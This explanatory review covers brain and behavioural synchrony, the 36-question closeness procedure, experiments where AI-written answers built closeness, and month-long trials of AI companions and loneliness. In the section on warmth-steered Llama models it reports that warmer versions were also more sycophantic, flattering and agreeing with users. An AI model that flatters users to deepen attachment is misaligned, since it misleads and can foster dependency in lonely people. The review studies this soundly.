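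The correlation was 0.389 for the couples and 0.102 for the strangers, and the strangers' figure was too low to rule out chance. The correlation appeared in gamma waves, fast rhythms of 30 to 60 cycles a second, over a brain area towards the back and side of the head that helps people understand what others are thinking. The researchers correlated changes in the strength of these waves, not the individual waves. Before the conversation, while the couples rested with a screen between them, their correlation was only 0.16.

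Gaze seemed to matter more than words. Couples and strangers talked for equally long and about similar things, so neither explains the difference in synchrony. In the couples, at least one person was looking at the other's face 93% of the time, compared with 79% in the strangers. The couples' correlation averaged 0.22 during those moments and 0.05 when neither was looking, though only six couples spent long enough looking elsewhere to be included in the second figure. Among the strangers, pairs that looked at each other more had more synchrony.

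Muscles in the face and neck also produce electrical activity in the gamma range. Kinreich and colleagues took several steps to remove it, but some could remain, and two people who nod or laugh together would then seem to have synchronised brains. The experiment did not include pairs of friends, so the couples' familiarity could explain the result just as well as their love.

### Why watching the same film can look like synchrony

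Two people in a cinema can seem synchronised without affecting each other, because a door slamming on the screen can make both their hearts jump. Comparing them with false pairs solves this problem if everyone watched the same film, because the strangers' hearts would have jumped at the same point.

In conversations, comparing real pairs with false pairs doesn't rule out synchrony caused by shared events. Anna and Ben hear the same joke at the same moment, but people in other conversations don't. A real pair can therefore be more synchronized than the false pairs even if neither person is adjusting to the other.

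Carollo, Bizzego and colleagues compared watching with talking in a 2025 experiment, *Interpersonal neural synchrony across levels of interpersonal closeness and social interactivity*. They recruited 142 pairs of close friends, romantic partners, or mothers and five-year-olds, and used light to track changes in blood oxygen in their brains. They expected free conversation to produce the most synchrony, and mothers and children to synchronize more than other pairs.

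Both predictions failed. Synchrony was highest while the pairs silently watched an animated film, slightly lower while they played the block-stacking game Jenga, and lowest while they talked. Mothers and children had the least synchrony. The differences between activities were small, and the mothers and children took the test in another country with different equipment. Still, synchrony can't be a simple measure of closeness if friends show more of it while watching a film than while talking to each other.

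### Synchrony over video and text

If gaze matters as much as Kinreich's results suggest, talking through a screen should weaken synchrony. In one experiment with 62 mothers and children aged 10 to 14, a conversation in the same room produced nine reliable links between regions of the two brains, compared with one link in a remote conversation.

*Investigating Face Processing in Online Interactions via UK-US Hyperscanning using fNIRS* (Hakim, Noah and colleagues, 2025) reviews three studies comparing adults interacting over video and in person. Synchrony was generally higher in person, but for problem-solving and creative tasks the pattern of links changed instead. One of the studies found that expressing appreciation could narrow the gap.

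Hakim's team then tested whether seeing a live face on a screen produces more synchrony than seeing a photograph. Twenty pairs, with one person in Britain and the other in the United States, silently looked at either a live video or a still picture of their partner. The live video produced no more synchrony than the picture. With so few pairs, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and webcams make people appear to look down, which prevents proper eye contact. Still, the result suggests that a moving, responsive face on a screen isn't always enough to increase synchrony.

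People who are texting can't see each other's faces, but Schwartz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Generation WhatsApp*, still found some synchrony. They recorded 65 mothers and their children, aged 12 on average, while each pair planned something enjoyable, once face to face and once by WhatsApp from separate rooms. They also matched each mother with the 64 children who weren't hers, which gave 4,160 false pairs. Real pairs had more synchrony than false ones in both conditions.

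Of the 16 links the researchers compared directly, eight were stronger face to face. The largest difference was 0.111 versus 0.097, on a scale from 0 to 1. People exchanged far more words in person, but word count had no clear relation to synchrony in the 17 pairs the researchers checked.

This gives some support to the idea that a text conversation can connect two people. But mother and child were working on the same plan at the same time, so their brains may have been responding to the same messages, as two people's brains respond to the same film. They also had about 12 years of shared history to draw on.

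The studies also found synchrony in different rhythms. Kinreich's couples synchronized only in gamma waves, while Schwartz and colleagues looked only at slower beta waves. In *Mother–Infant Brain-to-Brain Synchrony Patterns Reflect Caregiving Profiles*, synchrony appeared mainly in theta waves, which are slower still. Perhaps the rhythm changes with age and type of relationship, or perhaps "brain synchrony" covers several unrelated things.

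### Does synchrony bring people closer?

Carollo, Lim and colleagues (2021), in *Interpersonal Synchrony in the Context of Caregiver-Child Interactions*, link this kind of coordination to better relationships, more cooperation and more empathy. It is hard to tell which comes first. Couples who are already close may look at each other more, which may then produce the synchrony. To show that synchrony causes closeness, researchers have to create the synchrony themselves. Robots could help, because a programmer can make one move exactly in time with some people and slightly out of time with others.

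Khan and Blagrove point out that people often synchronise with strangers, so synchrony alone cannot show selectivity. Studies that compare partners provide better evidence. *A developmental framework of interpersonal neural synchrony* describes one in which children aged five to nine played with a caregiver and with an unfamiliar adult. Synchrony at the front of the brain was higher when they cooperated than when they competed, but only with the caregiver.

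More synchrony isn't always better. A mother who panicked whenever her baby did would be closely synchronised with it but wouldn't help it. *Movement Synchrony in the Psychotherapy of Adolescents With Borderline Personality Pathology* found that patients who moved more in time with their therapists reported greater improvement in their personality problems. But synchrony wasn't linked to a clinician's ratings of how well the patients were coping in daily life, and both patients and therapists rated sessions with more synchrony lower.

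### What an AI can match

A chatbot can adopt a user's wording and tone, and it replies within seconds. A voice companion could also match the speed and intonation of the user's speech, as people do with each other. The user may adjust in turn by writing longer messages or talking more slowly.

People can synchronize with something that doesn't respond to them. A jogger can keep time with a recorded song, even though the recording doesn't adjust to the jogger. A chatbot does respond, so its verbal coordination with a user is mutual, but physical coordination can run only one way, as with robot pets. A user's heart might slow as a calm voice slows, but the software has no heartbeat that could change in response.

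Even with a friend, people notice only the outward signs of what the other's body is doing, and text leaves out most of them. An AI system usually starts replying only after the user has sent a message, so it can't glance or murmur while the user is typing, or coordinate with the user within a split second as mothers do with infants.

A voice or an animated face could restore some of this, but a face might have to be very convincing. According to Hakim and colleagues, a brain region involved in thinking about other minds responds more to a live human face than to a human-like robot's.

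Synchrony would also be poor evidence of a bond with a machine, because a machine can easily produce it. A mirror is in perfect synchrony with whoever stands in front of it. A companion connected to a smartwatch could flash a light in time with the user's pulse, and the two signals would correlate almost perfectly although nothing in the user's body had changed. Researchers need to check whether the person follows the machine or the machine follows the person, as with Anna and Ben.

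Khan and Blagrove report that robot researchers have begun to measure synchrony. This is fairly easy, since the robot logs its own movements and a camera can record the person's. But the work they cite does not show that anyone synchronises with one robot more than with another.

A voice companion could test this. A long-time user could talk to her own companion while its speech gradually slowed and a wristband recorded her pulse. On other days, she could talk to an unfamiliar companion that slowed the same way, or listen to a recording of her own companion slowing. If the recording lowered her pulse as much as live conversation with her own companion did, she would only be following a sound, like the jogger. If her pulse fell most in that live conversation, both the responses and the particular partner would seem to matter.

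An AI companion could also affect synchrony between the people around it. *The infant parasympathetic nervous system is socially embedded* found that changes in a mother's nervous system predicted changes in her baby's a second later. That link weakened when text messages interrupted their time together and did not fully recover afterwards. Van den Heuvel, Mosińska and colleagues (2026), in *Maternal technoference decreases brain-to-brain synchrony during mother-infant interaction*, report that mothers' smartphone use also reduced brain synchrony. Neither study was about AI, but a companion that answers within seconds may be harder to put down than a conversation with a friend who takes an hour to reply.

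## Personal questions that make strangers close, with people and with chatbots

Conversation brings people closer partly through its timing and partly through what they tell each other. A chatbot has no obvious disadvantage in the second, since it can both ask and answer personal questions. Psychologists have a standard procedure that uses such questions to make two strangers feel close in under an hour, and researchers have now tried it with an AI in place of one of the strangers.

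### Thirty-six questions

In *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness* (1997), Aron, Melinat and colleagues paired students from a large psychology class who did not know each other. Each pair got three sets of twelve slips of paper, with a question or small task on each slip. One partner read a slip aloud, both answered the question or did the task, and they went on to the next. After 15 minutes they moved to the second set, whether or not they had finished the first, and after another 15 minutes to the third.

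The questions gradually become more personal. An early one asks whom you would most like to have as a dinner guest. The second set asks for your most terrible memory, and the third asks when you last cried in front of another person. Other pairs spent the same 45 minutes on small talk, with questions about the advantages of artificial Christmas trees and how they had celebrated Halloween.

Afterwards the students rated how close they felt to their partners on seven-point scales. One scale showed pairs of circles, labelled for the student and the partner, that overlapped to different degrees. Closeness averaged 4.06 after the personal questions and 3.25 after small talk. The difference is large for a psychology experiment, though it comes from only 50 pairs.

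Aron and colleagues also found no detectable effect on closeness from whether the partners agreed about important issues, whether they expected to like each other, or, on average, whether they knew that getting close was the aim. That leaves the tasks themselves as the explanation, but some of them involved more than disclosure, such as telling your partner what you like about them. The experiment therefore does not show that disclosure alone was responsible.

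On the circle scale, the students felt closer to their new partners than about 30% of similar students felt to the person closest to them. Aron and colleagues warn that people may use the scale differently in an experiment. They think the closeness felt much like that in ordinary relationships but probably came without loyalty, dependence or commitment. It would not count as a bond by Ainsworth's criteria, because it had no time to last.

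Later work showed that taking turns helps. Sprecher, Treger and colleagues (2013), in *Taking turns*, had some pairs of strangers alternate between asking and answering. In other pairs, one person did all the disclosing while the other listened. The pairs that alternated liked each other more and felt closer. The difference remained even after the other pairs swapped roles, when everyone had both disclosed and listened.

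### Why confiding brings people closer

One explanation is that disclosure is risky. Suppose Maya tells a new colleague that she once lost a job because of her drinking. He could now embarrass her or damage her career. If he replies that he went bankrupt at thirty, she could do the same to him. Each has trusted the other and has a reason to be discreet. Taking turns also keeps the risk small, because Maya can see how he treats one confidence before she offers another. In Sprecher's one-sided conversations, the person disclosing had to keep going without hearing anything comparable in return.

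Another explanation puts more weight on the reply. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) apply decades of research on close relationships to chatbots. They draw on a model in which closeness grows when someone discloses something and the response makes them feel understood, validated and cared for, even if the listener risks nothing.

Confiding may also affect the person who does it, whatever the listener says. *Self-disclosure and liking* (1994), which pooled earlier studies, found that people tend to like those who confide in them, confide more in those they already like, and come to like those they have confided in. The last effect could in principle occur with any listener, including a machine.

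A chatbot can write an understanding reply, so it should be able to make people feel close to it if closeness depends on the reply. If closeness depends on shared risk, this should happen only with people who believe the chatbot has something to lose, or who respond to its confidences as if it did.

### When an AI wrote the partner's answers

Most chatbot conversations take place in text, which is a disadvantage for building closeness. In an experiment reported in *Not such fast friends*, 286 pairs of strangers felt more connected after an intimate conversation than after small talk, and more connected after meeting face to face than after texting.

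*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes two overlapping online experiments that used a 15-minute text version of Aron's procedure. The participants were 492 students in Germany aged 18 to 35. Each answered eight questions, either small talk or more personal ones, and after each answer read a same-gender partner's answer to the same question.

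The partner's answers were all written in advance. The researchers had collected answers from students in a laboratory and used those of three men and three women. They had also asked PaLM 2, a Google language model, to invent six students and answer as each one. The prompt was a single sentence that did not mention warmth or openness. To make the exchange seem live, the software sometimes delayed an answer by a few seconds.

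Participants then rated closeness by choosing one of nine pairs of overlapping circles. The table gives each group's average rating. The figures in the last row are approximate because they are calculated from published averages for combined groups.

| What participants believed | Type of question | Person's answers | AI's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner is human | Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |
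| Partner is human | Personal | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Partner is an AI | Personal | 3.7 | 3.7 |

When participants believed they were talking to a person, the AI's answers to personal questions made them feel closer than real people's answers did. In small talk, real people's answers made them feel closer, but the difference was not statistically significant.

But the human partners may have been a weak comparison. Aron's students felt closer after personal questions than after small talk, while participants who read real people's answers did not. The students who wrote those answers believed that someone else in the same room would read them later, which may have made them guarded. The researchers had also asked them to answer within 90 seconds. Kleinert and colleagues acknowledge that people who were actively trying to build a relationship might do better than an AI.

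The label "AI" lowered closeness after personal questions from 4.17 to 3.72, averaged over both kinds of answer. Since participants read the same answers under either label, the difference must come from who they thought they were talking to. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI also wrote less, about 182 words instead of 198, but they still ended up about one point closer to it than they had been after the opening exchange of names and other basic facts.

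The paper's full title says that the AI did better only when labelled as human. The averages fit that description, but the label's effect did not differ reliably between the AI's answers and people's answers.

Kleinert and colleagues think the AI did well because it disclosed more. People hold back on emotional subjects because a listener might react badly or misuse what they hear, and those risks don't hold an AI back. Software that counted words about the self, emotions and social life gave the AI's answers an average score of 38, against 32 for the human ones. Participants tended to feel closer to partners whose answers scored higher, although the link was modest.

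This is a crude measure of disclosure. "I love my family" would score well even though it is not risky to admit, while a plain sentence about a prison term might score nothing. The result therefore shows that personal and emotional language goes with closeness, but doesn't necessarily show that taking risks does. Participants' own scores had no reliable connection with how close they felt, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that confiding creates closeness regardless of who is listening.

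It does show that people can feel close to a partner who isn't really taking a risk. The AI's characters had no treasured memories to share and no reputations to protect, yet their answers worked at least as well as those of people who had both. It seems to be enough that the partner appears to confide.

None of the answers, human or AI, responded to anything the participant had written. A real chatbot does respond, and that probably helps. *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports research in which feeling understood and validated by a chatbot tended to drive the sense of closeness. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which people discussed something stressful with a chatbot, and their stress fell most when the chatbot offered both sympathy and a disclosure of its own, rather than just one. PaLM 2 was also much less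 capable than the models people talk to now.

### More disclosure, lower well-being

Markus Heinrichs, one of the researchers, says in Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* (2026) that chatbots can offer positive, relationship-like experiences, particularly to people with few social contacts. A study of people who already use AI companions found less encouraging results for that group.

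Stanford University's *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users* (2026) describes a study by Yutong Zhang, Dora Zhao and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. They surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, 244 of whom also donated their complete chat transcripts. The survey included a standard questionnaire about well-being and asked how many friends and relatives each person felt able to talk to about personal matters. The researchers also assessed how willing people were to tell a chatbot sensitive things.

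Users who were more willing to share sensitive information with their AI companions tended to have lower well-being. Heavy use was also associated with lower well-being among people who had few others to talk to, and this link was strongest among those who had come to the app mainly for companionship. But heavy users who found their use meaningful, or took pride in it, had good well-being scores.

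These findings are correlations. The researchers did not assign anyone to confide more or less, so the study cannot show that confiding in a chatbot makes people feel worse. It is at least as plausible that people who feel worse confide more. The sensitive subjects included emotional distress, drug use and suicidal thoughts, and someone with more of these to talk about was probably already doing badly. Having nobody else to tell could also lead to both low well-being and confiding in a chatbot. Stanford University wrote in its summary that users with few social contacts "felt more lonely after seeking emotional support from chatbots", which is a stronger claim than a correlation can support.

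The researchers found the result striking because disclosure between people is usually associated with better well-being. Disclosure to chatbots may not be directly comparable, since people may save their worst troubles for software. In interviews that Smith and colleagues cite, some Replika users said they had told their companion secrets they had told nobody else.

To test for cause, researchers would have to randomly assign users either to confide in their companions for several weeks or to keep to lighter subjects. They could not ethically include people in crisis, for whom the answer matters most.

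The transcripts also suggest that companionship is more common than users' stated motives imply. Just under 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, but slightly more than half described a chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner, and more than 80% of the donated conversations centred on emotional or social support. People who donate their chats may not be typical, but some who come for entertainment evidently end up looking for comfort.

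### A partner with nothing to lose

Zhang and Zhao suspect that disclosing to a chatbot may do less good than disclosing to a person, because a chatbot cannot share personal information in return. However, in a four-week trial that Smith and colleagues cite, the text version of ChatGPT produced about as much self-disclosure as its users did, though nobody can use those disclosures against it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* lists shared vulnerability and physical presence among the parts of empathy that remain uniquely human.

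The user takes a real risk by confiding in a chatbot, because the company that runs the app stores what they say. Smith and colleagues report that people worry less about privacy when a chatbot seems more human, although the same people can read the conversation either way. Maya's colleague had a secret of his own at stake, but a user who confides in an app has no similar leverage over the company.

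A chatbot also doesn't choose its user. Part of the thrill of a new friendship is that the other person could have said no, and Smith and colleagues cite evidence that being chosen by someone selective is especially rewarding. In one experiment, people spent 20 minutes talking to a person face to face, a person online, or a Replika chatbot. The Replika conversations were the most positive in tone, but people liked the human partners more and found them more responsive. A company could program its companion to turn some users away, but that wouldn't amount to choosing unless the companion preferred some people to others.

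Smith and colleagues emphasize sacrifice most. Giving something up for a partner can feel good and improve the relationship, and supporting others is associated with lower mortality in the giver. A chatbot has no tangible needs, so its user cannot sit with it in hospital or lend it money. Some apps present the companion as needing the user, but replying to its claims of loneliness doesn't relieve anyone's loneliness. Smith and colleagues also worry that people who get used to a partner with no wishes of its own may find it harder to compromise with people.

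Some of the other limits they list are technical. In 2025 they described chatbots with such poor memories that users had to keep reminding them of basic facts. They expected this to improve soon, but better software does not give a chatbot needs.

People can feel close without making sacrifices. Aron's students made none for each other, and Smith and colleagues cite a survey in which 101 Replika users reported feeling closer to their Replika than to anyone they were asked about except a close family member. People who have stayed with an app are likely to rate it highly, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that closeness depends on sacrifice. The argument is more convincing as an account of what these users miss out on. Someone whose main relationship is with a chatbot may have few other chances to be needed, while someone who already makes plenty of sacrifices for small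 children and a sick parent may be glad of one relationship that requires none.

### Friends who are hard to replace

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides offer an explanation of why being needed matters so much. They start from a problem in banking. The people who most need a loan are often the least likely to repay it, so a cautious bank lends to people who need it less. Our ancestors faced a similar problem when they fell ill or were injured. They needed the most help when they had the least to offer in return, so anyone who helped only in exchange for favours would have done better to help somebody healthy.

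A person who is hard to replace is safer. If Maya is the only one who understands her friend's work, or the only one who can make him laugh, he would lose something if she died that no healthy stranger could supply, so he has a reason to help her even if she can never repay him. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that natural selection made people want to be valued this way and notice signs of who values them. On this view, true friends are people who are hard for each other to replace.

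An AI companion can meet half of this description. A user may find a character with a year of shared history impossible to replace, but nothing suggests that the user is irreplaceable to the companion, and the company loses one subscription if the user leaves.

The theory also helps explain the appeal of AI companions. A chatbot gives up nothing by helping, so it has no reason to desert someone who is ill, depressed or tedious. That is an advantage for a person whose friends have drifted away during a long illness. If the app charges, though, they lose this help when they can no longer pay, much as banks refuse loans to the people who most need the money.

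### Can a machine be a friend?

In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship*, John Danaher argues that it is reasonable to regard robots as friends, even by a demanding standard that goes back to Aristotle, in which friends share values and each wants the other's good for the other's own sake. He adds that robots that fall short of this standard could still fill other roles that friends have. Many other philosophers hold that a robot can only fake friendship.

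Danaher's argument depends on how we know that anyone is a friend. Maya cannot look inside her colleague's mind, but she believes he cares about her because he remembers her troubles, keeps her secrets and turns up when he says he will. Danaher argues that if such consistent behaviour is good enough evidence for a colleague, it should be good enough for a robot. *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle* applies similar reasoning to moral status, meaning whether something matters morally for its own sake. Danaher's position, which he calls "ethical behaviourism", is that a robot can have significant moral status if it behaves roughly like other beings that have it.

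Critics answer that we have evidence besides behaviour. Maya also knows that her colleague has a brain and a body like hers and grew up needing other people, so she can reasonably think his kindness comes with feelings like her own. A company trained the chatbot on enormous amounts of human writing and then shaped its replies, which would lead the chatbot to produce caring sentences whether or not it cared. Its behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of feelings than the same behaviour in a person.

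Another objection is that chatbots don't really disclose anything about themselves. Friends let each other see behind the appearances they keep up in public, and some critics consider this essential to friendship. A person who is always charming and never admits to anything is good company but not yet a friend. When a chatbot "admits" to a fear of the dark, it is not revealing anything it had been hiding. Defenders of robot friendship can reply that even friends sometimes hide what they think to spare each other's feelings, so a robot is no worse than a tactful friend, but tactful friends still confide in each other at other times.

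Danaher's standard is also harder for current chatbots to meet than it may appear. PaLM 2 wrote six life histories for Kleinert's experiments in a single session. A person who told six people different stories about their childhood would not seem like a consistent friend to anyone who heard them all. Danaher's defenders could reply that the friend is the character, not the underlying model, and that each character can be consistent. They would then have to accept that the company can create a new friend or change an existing one by editing text.

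The critics have the stronger argument about today's AI companions. Danaher is right that we never observe another person's care directly, but that does not mean care is just the behaviour we observe. If Maya learned that her colleague had been paid to follow a script for ten years and had felt nothing for her, she would not conclude that his reliability had made him her friend. She would probably still think that her own affection had been real and that some of his advice had been good.

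### If an AI had interests of its own

Much of this would change if things could go better or worse for the AI. A user could then hurt it or do it a real favour. Giving something up for its sake would be a sacrifice rather than a game, and telling a secret might leave the AI worse off. The relationship could be reciprocal in Ainsworth's sense, with each side sometimes looking after the other.

To be a friend, an AI would have to care about the particular user as well as have interests. A cat has interests but may care very little about the person who feeds it. The AI might also be talking to a million other people at the same time. Whether any one of them could be hard for it to replace would depend on what it wanted and what it remembered of them.

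The companion would also need to be free to refuse. If it had interests but had to be affectionate to whoever paid, it would be closer to a servant than a friend, and users would have reason to ask whether they should use it at all. The company's power to erase or rewrite it would raise moral questions about the companion as well as about the user who would miss it.

It would be hard to know that this had happened. A chatbot can already write that it is lonely or afraid of being deleted, because people have often written such things, so these statements would be weak evidence. Danaher would look at how the chatbot behaved over time. His critics would also want to know what inside the system produced that behaviour, and whether anything there could be harmed.

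## Month-long trials of AI company

People can feel close to a partner after 15 minutes of personal questions, but an attachment or a social bond has to last. Several research teams have asked people to talk to an AI for weeks and tracked how their feelings changed. The trials also test the common claim that AI companions relieve loneliness.

### Five levels of warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of varying how much a chatbot behaves like a friend. They recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

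The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta. The model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and the researchers found a pattern in those numbers associated with seeking a relationship with the user. Adding the pattern while the model was running made its replies warmer and more personal, and subtracting it made them colder and more formal.

The trial used the ordinary model, two colder versions and two warmer ones. The warm versions joked, described feelings and experiences of their own, and showed a growing interest in the user. The models were adjusted directly because users can talk a model out of written instructions, though instructions would have been simpler. In simulated conversations, a request to chat like close friends changed the style of instructed models a great deal but hardly affected a strongly adjusted model.

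The researchers randomly assigned people to the five versions. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters, such as health and relationships, or debated British policy, and whether the model could draw on earlier conversations.

The adjustment that made the models warmer also made them much more sycophantic in separate tests, meaning they flattered users and agreed with them more. Some of the effects of a warm model may therefore come from users being told they are right.

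### Liking and wanting

Enjoying something and feeling driven to seek it usually occur together, but they are separate reward processes, which psychologists call "liking" and "wanting". In addiction, someone can crave a drug while getting less and less pleasure from it. A milder case is a person who keeps checking their phone without enjoying it much. Lahousen and colleagues draw a similar distinction between the roles of dopamine and opioids in social contact.

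Kirk and colleagues relied on questionnaires rather than brain measurements. To measure liking, they asked participants after every conversation to rate how likeable and engaging the model was, from 0 to 100. In the first session, people with a warm version found it 11 points more engaging than people with a cold version found theirs. By the twentieth session the gap was four points, because the warm versions had lost about three points and the cold ones had gained slightly more. On average, people found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones.

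The main measure of wanting was a weekly rating. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement averaged six points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. It rose over the month for every version, and slightly faster for the warm ones. Over the same period, participants came to feel less understood by the model. This feeling declined faster with the warm versions, although participants still felt better understood by them overall.

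Excitement fades in human relationships too, and Kirk and colleagues accept that this would not be concerning if the relationship were deepening in other ways. They worry because people became sadder at parting while feeling less understood. People given a warm version were also about six points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those given a cold one. In the single-session group, the model's warmth made no detectable difference to this inclination a month later.

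People found the moderately warm version the most engaging, became most attached to it and were most interested in AI companionship afterwards. The warmest version had weaker effects on all three measures. Kirk and colleagues suggest that an AI that shows too much emotion or claims to have lived a life may put users off, much as robots that look almost human make people uncomfortable.

The team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. Newer models tended to be warmer, and the typical model from 2025 fell about halfway between the ordinary Llama and the moderately warm version. A general assistant can therefore be close to the most appealing setting even if nobody designed it as a companion.

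Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants became sadder about parting from the model while coming to like it less, which they treat as a sign of developing dependency. That figure is probably too high, because it counts even slight rises in sadness and slight falls in liking, and sadness tended to rise in general. Differences between versions of the model are more informative. The pattern was about four percentage points more common with warm versions than with cold ones, and about nine points more common in people who discussed emotional matters with a warm version than in those who debated policy with a cold one.

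### Is sadness after a chat separation distress?

Kirk and colleagues use the Friday question to measure separation distress, which is the protest, searching or grief that follows when a bonded partner becomes unavailable. It is a weak measure because on the first three Fridays the model was due to be available again on Monday, and because people also feel sad when a holiday or a television series ends.

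Most of the rise in sadness came on the last Friday, when participants were about to lose the model for good. Attachment could explain this, but they were also about to lose a daily routine, a small income and a study that 93% of them said they had enjoyed. Sadness also rose among people with the cold versions. The researchers never offered anyone another chatbot, so they could not tell whether a different one would have done just as well.

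A behavioural test at the end provides somewhat better evidence. The researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, but 44% of participants chose to do it. They had reported much more sadness than the others. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of twenty sessions as after a single session, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two groups.

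Some people may have said goodbye out of politeness or curiosity. A fairly high number also said goodbye to the coldest version, and about 16% of them felt more negative towards it afterwards.

The results on memory suggest that the tie was not very selective. People could easily tell whether their model remembered earlier conversations, but memory made little difference to most outcomes. If participants had been forming a tie to one particular partner, their shared history would probably have mattered more. But a month of short chats may not produce much worth remembering.

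In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to comparing partners by asking 110 people who already had an AI companion to talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, participants rated the new chatbot quite differently from their own companion, but the ratings began to converge from the third week. Participants' ratings of their own companion also strongly predicted their ratings of the new chatbot.

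Part of what users perceive in a companion may therefore come from expectations they bring to any chatbot. This is weak evidence against selectivity. However, Hwang's participants never had to choose between the two, and someone can describe two partners in similar terms while caring about only one. People who fill in the same questionnaire every week may also start to repeat their answers.

Better evidence of separation distress would come from users who lose a companion they chose for themselves, as happened when Replika and ChatGPT changed.

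### A better mood but no better health

Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires before and after the month, covering loneliness, social contact, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. They combined the answers into an emotional health score and a social health score. People who used a warm version of the AI did no better on either score than people who used a cold one.

On a 100-point scale, the warm versions improved people's mood during a conversation by about 2.5 points more than the cold ones did. This small benefit shrank over the weeks.

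People who talked about emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who debated policy, a difference few people would notice in themselves. Compared with the single-session group, those who discussed their emotions had not got worse, while those who debated policy had improved a little. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. That reading is reasonable, but it depends on comparing two groups that the team did not randomise against each other.

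A month with a warm version also led people to see their model as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points out of 100, though on average they still saw it as more of a tool. Their belief that AI systems are really conscious rose by five points. The warm and cold versions were the same model with its behaviour adjusted, so the rise shows how easily a chatbot's manner affects such beliefs, and is not evidence that the relationship was mutual.

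Everyone in the main trial talked to an AI, so its randomized comparisons show the effect of the AI's warmth but not the effect of having an AI to talk to at all. Other trials have tested the second effect more directly.

### Trials of loneliness

The most favourable results come from the shortest experiment. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, had people spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Chatting with the companion reduced loneliness about as much as chatting with a person, and more than watching YouTube. Participants benefited more from the companion than they had expected.

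The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited for failing a comprehension check, which left only 54 in the companion group. But the check seems to have confused people, and the results held when the researchers included the excluded people. In another experiment, they followed people for a week and found that the companion kept reducing loneliness.

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the relief mainly to feeling heard, the sense that someone has listened with attention, empathy and respect. They compared the companion with an AI assistant that expressed no empathy. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, the assistant also reduced loneliness, but only slightly.

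UBC researchers ran a two-week trial with 296 first-semester students. Each day, some texted a first-year student they did not know, some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and some wrote one sentence in a journal. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9% in students who texted a peer and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups.

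Students sent Sam about as many messages as they sent their peers, and Sam's replies expressed more empathy than the peers' did. But students expressed much less empathy to Sam than to each other. The researchers suggest that people feel less lonely when they can look after someone as well as be looked after, which is similar to Smith and colleagues' argument about sacrifice. The trial did not test this directly, because it had no group of students paired with a peer they could not help.

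The peers had other advantages too. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that each pair met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, and that a fellow student can invite someone to a study group or a campus event. A third of the pairs exchanged contact details at the end. Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, which limited how much Sam could help.

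In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks with either a companion chatbot or word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. After one and two weeks, the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect with others. The chatbot may have encouraged them to seek company, or it may have left them wanting more connection than it could provide.

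A team from MIT and OpenAI ran a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use. An earlier version of the paper reported that some kinds of chatbot use seemed to ease loneliness at first, and news articles still repeat this.

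Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so people who were already struggling may have talked to it more.

The least favourable results come from the largest experiment. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Osmonbekov (2026) gives the number of participants as 12,365 in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Those who had the conversations enjoyed them, but became lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the control group. They also ate dinner alone more often and spent less time with friends and family.

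An experiment this large can detect very small effects. Fréget and colleagues calculated in their *Pre-Analysis Plan* that they could reliably detect a change of 0.06 standard deviations if 8,000 people finished. That is about the size of the difference Kirk's team found between emotional and political conversations. The French result is good evidence about the direction of the effect, but the rise in loneliness may be small even though it is statistically significant.

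| Trial | People and length | Comparison | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 296 after exclusions, 15 minutes | Another person, YouTube or doing nothing | Fell about as much as with another person |
| UBC | 296 students, two weeks | A peer or a one-sentence journal | Fell about 2% with the chatbot, 2% with the journal and 9% with a peer |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, four weeks | Other versions of the chatbot | No significant difference between versions |
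| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults, four weeks | Warmer or colder versions | No significant difference in social health, which includes loneliness (0.04 standard deviations) |
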